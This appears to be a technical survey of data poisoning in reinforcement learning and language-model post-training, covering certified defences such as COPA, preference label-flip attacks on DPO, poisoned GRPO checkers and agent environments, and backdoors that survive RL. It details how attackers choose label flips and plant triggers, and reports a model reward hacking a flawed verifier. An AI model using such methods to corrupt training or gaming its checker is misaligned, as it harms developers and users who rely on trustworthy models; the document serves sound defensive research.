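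Most deep reinforcement learning uses nonlinear models. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, run a batch of episodes, use them to estimate how the policy's parameters should change, and take a small step in that direction. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), Xuezhou Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who can rewrite everything that happens in a share ρ of the episodes. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a policy that falls short of the best one by less than a constant times ρ.

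Natural policy gradient, a standard method, comes within about √ρ of the best policy when the attacker corrupts a fraction ρ of episodes and can't make rewards arbitrarily large. For attackers who can, the paper adds a filter that removes samples which pull the estimate unusually far from the rest. With the filter, the guaranteed shortfall is about ρ^(1/4), which is weaker because it covers a more powerful attacker. If the attacker corrupts 1% of episodes, the two bounds are about 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants. A neural-network version of the filtered method did well under attack in simulated robot tasks, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the theory relies on assumptions that an ordinary neural network doesn't meet.

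### Learning from a poisoned record

The same four researchers studied stored datasets in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an attacker can alter a share ρ of the recorded transitions. They proved that in a linear problem with d features, no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times dρ, even if the attacker changes only the rewards.

The number of features matters because the attacker can concentrate on one of them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 500 for each of 20 actions, and each action has its own feature. An attacker who can alter 1% of the data can change 100 records. Spreading the changes evenly would alter only 1% of the records for each action, but concentrating them on a single action alters 20% of its records, which may be enough to make a poor action look like the best. In ordinary supervised learning, robust methods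 can avoid this dependence on the number of features because their error is averaged over all the data, whereas a policy that picks the falsified action suffers the full error every time.

The paper's algorithms come close to this limit when the data cover every feature well. Many datasets don't. Hospital records, for example, contain few cases of treatments that doctors avoid. The algorithm then has to lower its estimates for rarely recorded actions, and it needs to know ρ to decide by how much. The paper proves that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ρ when coverage is poor. Unlike an online agent, an offline agent can't test its guesses by acting on them. Wu and colleagues' COPA paper cites this work as proof that offline agents are strictly harder to protect than online ones.

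#### Practical methods with weaker guarantees

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) began *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* by testing existing algorithms on datasets with altered states, actions, rewards or transitions. Implicit Q-learning held up best. It learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem to have turned out well. A false value can therefore change an action's weight but can't lead the agent to an action that nobody recorded.

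Their robust version learns Q-values with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme errors. Under the usual squared error, a record whose target is off by 10 has ten times as much influence on the estimate as one that is off by 1, whereas under a Huber loss with a threshold of 1, the two have equal influence. The method also trains several Q-value estimates and uses one near the low end of their range, which protects against falsely high values. Yang and colleagues give some theoretical support for the original algorithm's resilience, but the evidence for the robust version is mainly experimental. This makes it closer to an ordinary defence than to the algorithms above, though it is much easier to use with a neural network.

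### Defences that know something about the attacker

A defender who knows what the attacker is trying to do can sometimes use the altered rewards to infer something about the original ones. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that causes the target policy to outperform all others by a fixed margin, as in Ma and colleagues' attacks.

In the two-action example, suppose the attacker wants B to win by 0.1 and measures the attack's size by the square root of the summed squared changes in reward. The smallest attack lowers A from 1.0 to 0.75 and raises B from 0.6 to 0.85. The defender sees only 0.75 and 0.85. Their gap of 0.1 is what this attacker would produce, so the defender can infer that A's true reward may be higher by some amount x and B's lower by the same x. Choosing between A and B by coin toss earns the agent 0.8 on average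 whatever x is, instead of the 0.6 the attacker intended, even though the agent never learns which action is better.

The defence can fail if it underestimates the attacker's margin. Suppose the defender believes the margin is 0.1 but the attacker uses 0.2, so the altered rewards are 0.7 and 0.9. The defender thinks the gap is too large to be the result of an attack, so it trusts the rewards, always takes B and earns 0.6. Overestimating the margin is safer, but it makes the agent hedge between actions when nobody has attacked. Banihashem and colleagues cover both known and unknown margins, and their guarantee applies to the agent's performance under the true rewards.

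Another defence is to obtain a few rewards that the attacker can't alter. Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted rewards relies on trustworthy information of this kind, and "Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification" calculates how much an agent needs. The number of verified rewards has to grow only with the logarithm of training time, however much the attacker alters the rest.

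The number of checks needed grows slowly with the length of the run. Suppose A and B still average 1.0 and 0.6, but individual rewards vary at random over a range of width 1. The agent checks each action n times and then commits to the one with the higher average. A standard inequality limits the chance of choosing wrongly to e^(−0.16n). Checking each action 58 times brings that chance below 1 in 10,000 for a run of 10,000 steps, and 87 times brings it below 1 in a million for a run of a million steps. The attacker's budget doesn't appear in this calculation, so a defence based on verified rewards works even against an attacker who never stops. But the result is for bandits, where the agent can check an action without first having to find the state in which it matters.

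### Certifying a policy by vote

COPA, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the first method to compute certificates against poisoning for general offline reinforcement learning. It divides the recorded trajectories into groups and trains a separate policy on each. At each step, the policies vote and the agent takes the most popular action.

COPA assigns each trajectory to a group using a fixed formula that depends only on that trajectory's own contents. For Atari games, the formula starts from the sum of all the pixel values in the trajectory. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore affects only one group, and so only one vote. If the assignment depended on a trajectory's position in the dataset, adding one at the start could move all the others into different groups.

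Suppose a developer has 50 groups, and in some state 35 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate. An attacker who poisons nine groups can turn nine votes, making the result 26 to 24, so the agent still brakes. With ten groups, the result is a tie at 25 to 25. COPA breaks ties by a fixed order of actions. If that order favours braking, the attacker needs an eleventh group. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter the action is

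K = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here K is 9 or 10.

COPA counts replacing a trajectory as two changes, so a K of 9 covers an attacker who replaces four trajectories but not one who replaces five.

The certificate makes no assumption about what an altered trajectory contains or how the policies learn, so it allows for a single false trajectory giving the attacker complete control of the policy trained on the group that contains it. Wu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, K can't be any larger. In practice, one bad trajectory among thousands may have little effect, so the policy is probably harder to change than the certificate indicates.

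The same argument works in reverse for a developer who has only the poisoned dataset. If the vote there is 35 to 15 and the attacker made at most nine changes, training on the clean data would have produced the same action. This also holds in states that contain a backdoor trigger, as long as the developer counts the votes in those states too.

#### Pooling votes over time

Votes are often closest at the moments that matter most, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong. COPA can protect these moments by adding up the votes from several recent states. Wu and colleagues give an example with six policies and two actions. In the current state the vote is tied at 3 to 3, so poisoning one policy can change the result. Over the last seven states, the total is 36 to 6. Each poisoned policy can now switch seven votes, so poisoning two policies can only narrow the total to 22 to 20, which leaves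 the action unchanged.

This works when the right action usually stays the same from one moment to the next. It helped in Freeway, an Atari game in which the player mostly moves forward across a road. It made the agent too slow to react in Breakout, where the paddle often changes direction, and in a highway-driving simulation.

The table shows average scores for the DQN algorithm, a form of deep Q-learning, with 50 groups. "Pooled" means adding up votes from four states.

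| Task | Ordinary training | COPA | COPA, pooled | Average certified changes, COPA | Average certified changes, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Pooling clearly lowered scores in Breakout, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the scores for ordinary training varied so much between runs. COPA also takes more computation when the agent acts, because 50 networks have to vote. A version that chooses how many states to pool took 79 seconds to play a run of Freeway, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

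The certified numbers of changes are very small compared with the datasets. The Freeway dataset contains 121,892 trajectories, so 17 changes affect only about 0.014% of them. Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies can certify only 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Tolerating changes to 1% of the Freeway trajectories would take at least 2,438 groups of about 50 trajectories each, and a policy trained on so little data might perform too poorly to be useful.

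#### Certifying the total score

An agent can take the certified action in most states and still do badly because of one changed decision. COPA therefore has a second certificate, for the lowest total reward that a given number of changes to the training data could cause. It works out which actions an attacker could produce in each state, follows every path that could result, and reports the lowest total reward among them.

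The number of paths grows very quickly. If an attacker could cause either of two actions in each of 20 successive states, there would be about a million paths. Wu and colleagues searched only the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout, in which an unpoisoned agent scores only 4 and 2 points respectively. The search also requires a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

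### Certifying a policy with noise

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by using differential privacy, a technique designed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A training method is differentially private if changing one record has only a small effect on the probability of each possible outcome. This means an observer of the trained model can't tell whether a particular person's record was included, and someone who alters a few records can't have much effect on the model.

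To achieve this, the developer limits how far any one trajectory can move the network's parameters in a single update, then adds random noise. Training becomes a lottery over possible policies, and poisoning can change the odds only slightly. If D is the clean dataset and D̃ is a poisoned one, then for any set S of policies

P(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D̃ gives a policy in S) + δ

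Here ε and δ measure the privacy loss. They are small when the noise is strong and grow with the number of records the attacker changes. If returns lie between 0 and b, and the expected return without poisoning is J, it follows that the expected return with poisoning is at least

e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

For example, if b is 100, J is 80, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, the poisoned agent's expected return is at least 48.5. If more altered records raise ε to 1, the guaranteed minimum falls to 29.4. The paper gets better results from a related definition called Rényi differential privacy, which measures the privacy loss over many training updates more precisely.

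This approach needs no search through possible paths, and it works in environments with random outcomes and for continuous actions. Liu and colleagues call it "multi-level" because it can certify either individual actions or the expected return, and can count either altered trajectories or transitions.

To certify an action, the developer trains many policies with different random noise and counts their votes, as in COPA. These are only a sample of the policies that the random training could produce, so the margin has to be large enough to rule out chance. If two actions were equally likely, one of them would get at least 35 of 50 votes about 0.7% of the time. The paper allows only a 0.1% chance of error, so the 35 to 15 vote that certifies nine changes in COPA would certify none here. Nearly unanimous votes can certify many more changes than in COPA, where the limit is half the number of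 policies.

The table gives the results for DQN. COPA again uses 50 groups, and the last two columns show how many trajectories an attacker can alter without changing the agent's action.

| Game | Training | Average score | Average certified | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Private method without noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 37 |
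| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Breakout | Private method without noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 | 98 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |

At the noise levels that give about the same score as COPA, the agents lose 17% of their score in both Freeway and Breakout. The average certificate in Freeway is almost six times COPA's. In Breakout the average is only slightly larger, 7.6 against 6.6, even though the highest is four times as large. The paper's headline claim of certificates five times larger refers to the highest values, so it is a poor guide to a typical moment in Breakout. The loss of score also depends on the learning algorithm. With C51, another form of deep Q-learning, the strongest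 noise cut the Breakout score from 389.3 to 102.7.

#### Seven per cent against 0.008%

Liu and colleagues also report that their method limits the loss of return to 50% when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, while COPA does so only up to 0.008%. These percentages appear to come from datasets of very different sizes, so the almost 900-fold difference may overstate how much stronger the method is.

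The newer paper's Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% of it is 70 trajectories. COPA's 0.008% can't refer to the same dataset, because it would be less than a tenth of one trajectory. It fits the 121,892 trajectories in the original COPA experiments, where it comes to about ten. The improvement on Freeway is therefore from about ten trajectories to 70. On Breakout, it is from about 16 trajectories (0.0075%) to about 75 (2.05%). The two guarantees also aren't quite comparable, because COPA's figures apply only to the short runs that its search can handle, while the new guarantee covers the expected return of the whole policy.

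### How far a certificate can be trusted

A certificate covers only attacks within its budget. In the earlier example, a contributor supplies 200 of 10,000 trajectories, which is far more than COPA can certify with 50 groups. Zhao and colleagues' backdoor attack altered 5% of the records. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, that could mean 49 whole trajectories, which is within the Freeway certificate at noise level 2 but far outside the average certificate for Breakout. If the attacker altered single steps scattered across the dataset, the same 5% could affect every trajectory.

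The unit of the budget therefore matters as much as its size. At noise level 2 in Freeway, the certificate for individual transitions covers 145 transitions on average. A trajectory in that dataset has about 2,000 transitions, so a contributor who submits one false recording exceeds that limit. The certificate for whole trajectories covers an average of 58.7 trajectories, which is easily enough for that contributor but not for an intruder who edits one step in each of 100 trajectories. A developer has to choose which kind of attacker to defend against before training, because the two certificates come from different training methods. Liu and colleagues suggest a combined method as future work.

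Neither COPA nor the noise-based method protects against an attacker who changes the training software. Wu and colleagues say users should not rely on COPA if an attacker can modify the training algorithm, so it does not cover malicious components such as TrojanentRL.

A certificate guarantees only that poisoning has not changed the action. If a large majority of the policies would vote for the wrong action even without poisoning, the defence still certifies it.

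#### Certified and observed losses

Liu and colleagues attacked their own agents to compare certified returns with actual ones. In Half-Cheetah, they either replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers or reversed their signs. The agent's average return without an attack was 87.0.

| Share of trajectories altered | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
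| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

With 20% of the trajectories altered, the agent kept 70% of its return under the stronger attack, but the certificate guaranteed only 27%. The certificate may be partly to blame for the gap by being too pessimistic, but both attacks were also simple, and neither searched for the most damaging trajectories to alter. The results show only that the worst possible attack would leave the agent with an average return between 23.2 and about 61.0.

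To calculate a certified return, a developer also has to know the agent's return without an attack. Liu and colleagues measured it by playing 500 games in a clean simulator. A hospital can't test a treatment policy that way, so it would normally use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. An attacker can poison those records too.

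Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, made small changes to 3% to 5% of the recorded states. This caused errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the best policy in a simulated HIV-treatment task, and more than 100% in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The attacker knew the data, the policy under evaluation and the estimation method. Lobo and colleagues consider this realistic in healthcare because developers often publish their models for others to check.

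Small alterations can cause large errors because many evaluation methods weight each recorded trajectory by multiplying one ratio per step. The product measures how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce that trajectory. If tampering raises each ratio from 1 to 1.2, the weight of a ten-step trajectory rises from 1 to 6.2. Of the five methods Lobo and colleagues tested, two that rescale these weights were relatively robust, but none comes with a guarantee against poisoning. If an offline agent can't be tried out safely, its certified return therefore depends on an estimate that the same attacker may have altered.

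### Why robustness to false inputs is not enough

A policy can also have certificates against evasion. *CROP*, on which COPA's search is based, certifies the actions and total reward of a trained policy when an attacker perturbs its observations. It uses smoothing, averaging the policy's decisions over many slightly altered versions of each observation so that no small change has much effect. Its certificates closely resemble COPA's, but they start from a finished policy π and limit how much π(s) can change when someone alters s, whereas poisoning changes π itself.

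In the two-action example, an agent that takes B whatever its light sensor reads is perfectly robust to evasion, because no false reading can change its action. A poisoner who makes B look better than A in every state produces exactly this agent. A certificate against evasion would then guarantee that the agent keeps taking the action the poisoner wanted, even when its sensor readings are false.

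Protection against poisoning doesn't prevent evasion either. Suppose 50 policies trained with COPA all learn to take A when the light is off and B when it is on. The vote is unanimous, so the certificate covers 24 or 25 changes to the training data. An evasion attacker who makes the sensor read "on" when the light is off changes the input to all 50 policies, so they all vote for B.

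## Poisoning the reinforcement learning of language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text, which may be a command for a computer to run. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text taken mostly from the public web, and then fine-tune it to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model answers prompts, a person or a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

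Poisoning seemed a remote threat to game-playing agents and robots because outsiders could seldom interfere with their training. Language models take in outside data at more points in training, some much easier for attackers to reach than others.

### Where outside data can enter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Some developers pay workers for these labels, and others use public datasets. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, infers its labels from votes on Reddit, so anyone with an account could have influenced them. Private labels are harder for outsiders to influence, but the labellers themselves may be hostile, as in the sabotage that a participant described to Grosse and colleagues.

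The developer then usually trains a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. An attacker can corrupt this network without access to it by putting false labels in its training data. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is an answer's score. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, people prefer A about 73% of the time.

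Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and 73% of the labels comparing them favour A. If random mistakes reverse 30% of these labels, A is still preferred in 59% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the two answers correctly. An attacker who reverses only labels that favour A can make B look better by changing just over 23% of these labels. If comparisons of this kind make up 1% of the dataset, the attacker has to change less than 0.25% of all the labels in it.

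For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judgement with verifiable rewards, and outsiders may then supply the tasks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that data for the later stages of training is usually private and safe, but their clean training used a public preference dataset and public command-line tasks. Large companies can write and guard their own tasks. Smaller developers probably rely on public ones, so the old assumption that attackers lack access to training is much weaker for them.

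The automatic checker usually runs on the developer's own machine, but the unit tests and known answers it uses often come with the tasks. Someone who contributes a task can therefore also contribute a faulty check.

Models that act as agents also train in environments such as websites and code repositories. Outsiders can change live web pages and propose changes to public code. A developer who trains on a private copy can keep out later changes, but not changes made before the copy was made.

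Attackers need the least access to poison user feedback, as the chatbot Tay showed, but other users' feedback dilutes the attack. If 100 fake accounts each submit ten ratings, they contribute only 0.1% of a million ratings, though they could supply most of the ratings on an unusual topic.

### Earlier attacks on human feedback

Early attacks altered the labels used to train a reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2024) planted a backdoor that made a language model misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger word such as "SUDO". RankPoison (Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a model's answers much longer when a trigger was present. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes both attacks. After these attacks, Fu and colleagues introduced PoisonBench, a benchmark that measures how vulnerable language models are to data poisoning.

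Most of this work was experimental. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says that earlier work focused less on theory, and that nobody had analysed reversed labels mathematically. Adding new comparisons was better understood. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* found that an attacker who can only add comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

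Training methods have changed since those early attacks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model, and training with verifiable rewards doesn't need preference labels. Language models also now run commands, so a poisoned model can damage a user's computer as well as write harmful text.

### How a flipped label reverses an update

DPO is a form of offline RLHF, because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. It starts with a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the fine-tuned model, and adjusts a new policy, π. For a prompt where people preferred answer A to answer B, DPO minimises this loss:

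−log σ(βh), where h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))

h measures how much more the new policy favours A over B than the reference policy does. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the policy moves from the reference. A larger h gives a smaller loss, so training raises A's probability relative to B's.

Flipping the label changes the loss to −log σ(−βh), so training lowers h. The table shows in which direction and how strongly training pushes h when β = 1.

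| h before the update | Correct label | Flipped label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.88 | −0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | 1 |

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference policy chooses each half the time. Training starts at h = 0. If one update moves h by the full amount in the table, the correct label raises A's probability to 62%, and the flipped label lowers it to 38%.

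A flipped label pushes hardest when the model has already learned the right preference. But the difference between the push from a flipped label and the push from the correct one is β throughout training, so an attacker can calculate the effect of a flip before training begins.

### Choosing which labels to flip

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves a version of this result for log-linear policies, a simple kind of policy that chooses answers according to a weighted sum of their features. The gradient determines the next change to the weights, and flipping a label shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features.

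The attacker starts with a target policy and calculates the pull, g, that the clean data would exert on training away from that policy. The attack succeeds if and only if the shifts produced by the flipped labels add up to −g. Finding the smallest such set of flips is NP-hard in general, so the paper gives two approximate methods, one that searches for a small set as a whole and one that builds a set one label at a time.

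The paper limits the length of each answer's feature vector to 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where ‖g‖ is the strength of the pull. If ‖g‖ is 20 and β is 1, an exact attack needs at least ten flips. A smaller β weakens each flip, but it usually changes g as well, so a developer can't assume that halving β doubles the number of flips needed.

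The attacker has to flip more labels when the comparisons are varied. Suppose each flip shifts the gradient by at most 1 and the attacker has to cancel a gradient of size 5. Five flips may be enough if all the shifts point in the same direction, but the attacker needs at least 25 if they are all at right angles to one another. The paper turns this calculation into a certificate that rules out every attack using fewer than a certain number of flips. The certificate applies to one target policy at a time, and an attack it doesn't rule out may still be impossible.

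However, variety among the shifts also makes a good set of flips easier to find. When the shifts point in similar directions, the method that builds the set one label at a time can select one useful flip in place of another. It is guaranteed to find the right set only when the shifts differ enough.

The paper tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. On 50 comparisons with seven flips to find, both methods found all seven, the one-at-a-time method in about 0.00014 seconds and the other in 0.69 seconds. The resulting policy was about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the target. The faster method also came close to the target policy on 401 comparisons with ten flips to find, about 2.5% of the labels.

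The target policy in these tests was defined by a set of flips chosen in advance. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find an effective set of flips when one exists, but not that flipping seven labels can impose any behaviour the attacker wants. The policies were also log-linear models, not full language models. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so an attacker can't calculate it exactly in advance.

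### Discarding the most influential comparisons

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It uses the fact that a flip's strength doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so a developer doesn't need to know which labels are false to calculate how much damage each one could do.

The developer assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels. A method called Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the greatest potential effect and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

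Deleting the most influential comparisons from a dataset protects DPO training against flipped labels only when some comparisons matter much more than others. Suppose a dataset has ten comparisons. Flipping either of two labels would shift that comparison's gradient by 2, and flipping any of the other eight would shift it by 0.5. DPO averages the gradients over all ten, so an attacker who flips two labels can shift the average by up to 0.4. If the developer deletes the two most influential comparisons, the attacker can shift it by at most 0.125. But if flipping any label would shift its comparison's gradient by 1, deleting two comparisons raises the largest possible shift in the average from 0.2 to 0.25, because DPO then averages over eight comparisons instead of ten.

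The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. It measured the resulting policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, which is zero when the two policies behave identically.

| Attack | Standard comparison | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the most influential labels | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
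| Flip labels to reach a target policy | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

In the second row, all three methods also had a penalty for moving far from the reference policy.

Trimming did very well against the first attack because it deletes the comparisons that the attack tends to select. The second attack is a better test because it selects labels for their combined effect. Trimming reduced the divergence by only 9.3% against this attack, and Soft-Trim-K reduced it by 4.9%.

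In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, losing clean data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The paper describes 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what a real attacker would do. The defence has therefore been shown to help mainly against attacks that may be larger than most attackers could manage.

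The developer also has to choose K. The method's guarantee no longer applies if the attacker flips more than K labels, but a developer who sets K much too high discards useful data. The guarantee covers log-linear policies, and the paper includes only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

### When a program gives the reward

Training with verifiable rewards often uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same task several times, and a program checks each answer. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

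Suppose the checker gives one of four answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the accepted answer more likely.

This calculation weakens some of the reward attacks described earlier. If an attacker changes the accepted answer's reward from 1 to 20, its advantage is still 1.73. Adding the same bonus to all four rewards doesn't change the advantages either. But if the checker accepts a wrong answer and rejects the right one, the wrong answer gets the full advantage of 1.73, even though every reward is still 0 or 1. For GRPO, the share of tasks altered is therefore a more useful measure of the attack budget than the size of the false rewards.

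*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) says that poisoned preference labels can't affect GRPO, because GRPO doesn't use preference labels. But GRPO can still be poisoned in other ways. The paper cites an attack by Blagoev and colleagues on a decentralised version of GRPO, in which untrusted computers generate some of the answers. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding poisoned tasks to the training data.

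A flawed checker can also ruin training without an attacker. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. This is reward hacking, but an attacker could get the same result by deliberately introducing such a flaw and letting the model learn to exploit it. An investigator would then have trouble telling whether the flaw was deliberate.

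Research on checkers deals mainly with mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together work on noisy rewards, and *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to spend a limited budget on audits by a stronger checker. Audits could also help against poisoning. If 1% of tasks are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are poisoned, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a poisoned task, which may be difficult if its answer is correct and its check works.

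### Poisoned environments for agents

An agent's training environment can also be hostile. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied environments that corrupt the records developers collect from agents and then use as demonstrations for fine-tuning. These environments resemble the malicious simulators described earlier, but they poison the agent through imitation instead of through rewards.

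Boisvert and colleagues also altered fine-tuning data directly and tested base models that already contained a backdoor. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. Four guardrail models, which screen for unsafe behaviour, and a defence based on the model's weights all failed to stop the leaks. They call for careful checks on data collection and on models from other suppliers.

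Environments could corrupt reinforcement learning more directly, by causing mistakes to be rewarded. Suppose an agent is learning to shop online, and its checker gives a reward whenever the website displays an order confirmation. A hostile website could display one after the agent chose the wrong product, and the checker would reward the mistake even though it was working as designed. A developer could reduce this risk by checking the order through a system that the website's owner doesn't control.

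### Backdoors that survive reinforcement learning

Several recent studies planted backdoors in language models before reinforcement learning. These backdoors can survive reinforcement learning, but the attacks don't poison it. An attack poisons reinforcement learning only if it alters the tasks, rewards, preferences or experience the model learns from during that stage.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's November report on coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to malicious activity. This includes remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. A developer may or may not use a poisoned dataset for reinforcement learning. A tampered checkpoint contains the harmful behaviour before that stage starts, so checking the rewards won't reveal it.

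Hu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used clean data for every later stage. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, instead started with models that already contained a backdoor and trained them as an unsuspecting developer would.

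| Study | What the attacker altered | Parameters | Success just before reinforcement learning | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining text | 4 billion | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Published model | 3 billion | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Published model | 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Published model | 30 billion | 7% | 8% |

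Zhan and colleagues' backdoors all worked 100% of the time before the developer's clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed most of their effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. The small changes in the table mean little, because each rate comes from 100 tests.

The two studies also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted one malicious command as a success, while Zhan and colleagues allowed one attempt. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7% over 32 attempts. The table therefore doesn't show that poisoned pretraining text is more effective than a tampered model.

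Reinforcement learning on clean tasks probably leaves these backdoors in place because the trigger seldom or never appears, which is also why further training failed to remove SCAB from game-playing agents. Zhan and colleagues found no malicious commands in their tests without a trigger. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand fine-tuning. Doing this with the 7-billion-parameter model raised Zhan and colleagues' success rate after both stages from 20% to 76%.

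In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning as part of a backdoor attack on coding models. They planted the backdoor through poisoned demonstrations, which also made the models worse at programming. Reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor, which worked up to 96.2% of the time. In an optional version, the attacker also adjusts the rewards to make the backdoor more or less effective. This is a borderline case of poisoning because the altered rewards shape the policy, but the attacker runs the training and isn't deceiving a developer about the rewards.

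An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could do this in a capable agent, and reports that advanced AI agents can detect the unusual edits. Like InfrectroRL, the attack on game-playing policies, this is model tampering rather than data poisoning. Checking for edited neurons may not reveal a backdoor that training has spread across many parameters.

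### Whether the imbalance persists

Language models have their own test-time attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its safety training should prevent. The two surveys counted earlier deal mainly with games, robots and vehicles, so they can't show how research on these attacks compares with research on poisoning.

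Test-time attacks still often require less access. In Zhan and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has to supply a tampered model and then place a trigger in a file the agent reads. Someone who can edit that file could try prompt injection without tampering with the model. A backdoor may be worth the extra effort, though, if its trigger looks harmless and gets past filters designed to catch hidden instructions.

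Hu and colleagues' most successful trigger was a file path containing a company's name. Such a path could already exist on the victim's computer, so the attacker wouldn't have to edit anything after training. After reinforcement learning, this trigger worked for 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to insert. Poisoning therefore has an advantage over prompt injection when the attacker can influence a model's training but not its later inputs.

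Defences against poisoning lag behind attacks in research on human preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites nine papers on preference attacks and eight on robust training, but says that the eight mainly deal with random errors or changes in the data. As far as its authors know, theirs is the first version of DPO designed to resist deliberately flipped labels.

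That comparison is narrow, and methods for random errors may also partly protect against an attacker. But a developer can't rely on this because, as the Bradley–Terry example showed, an attacker can do more damage than random errors with fewer false labels.
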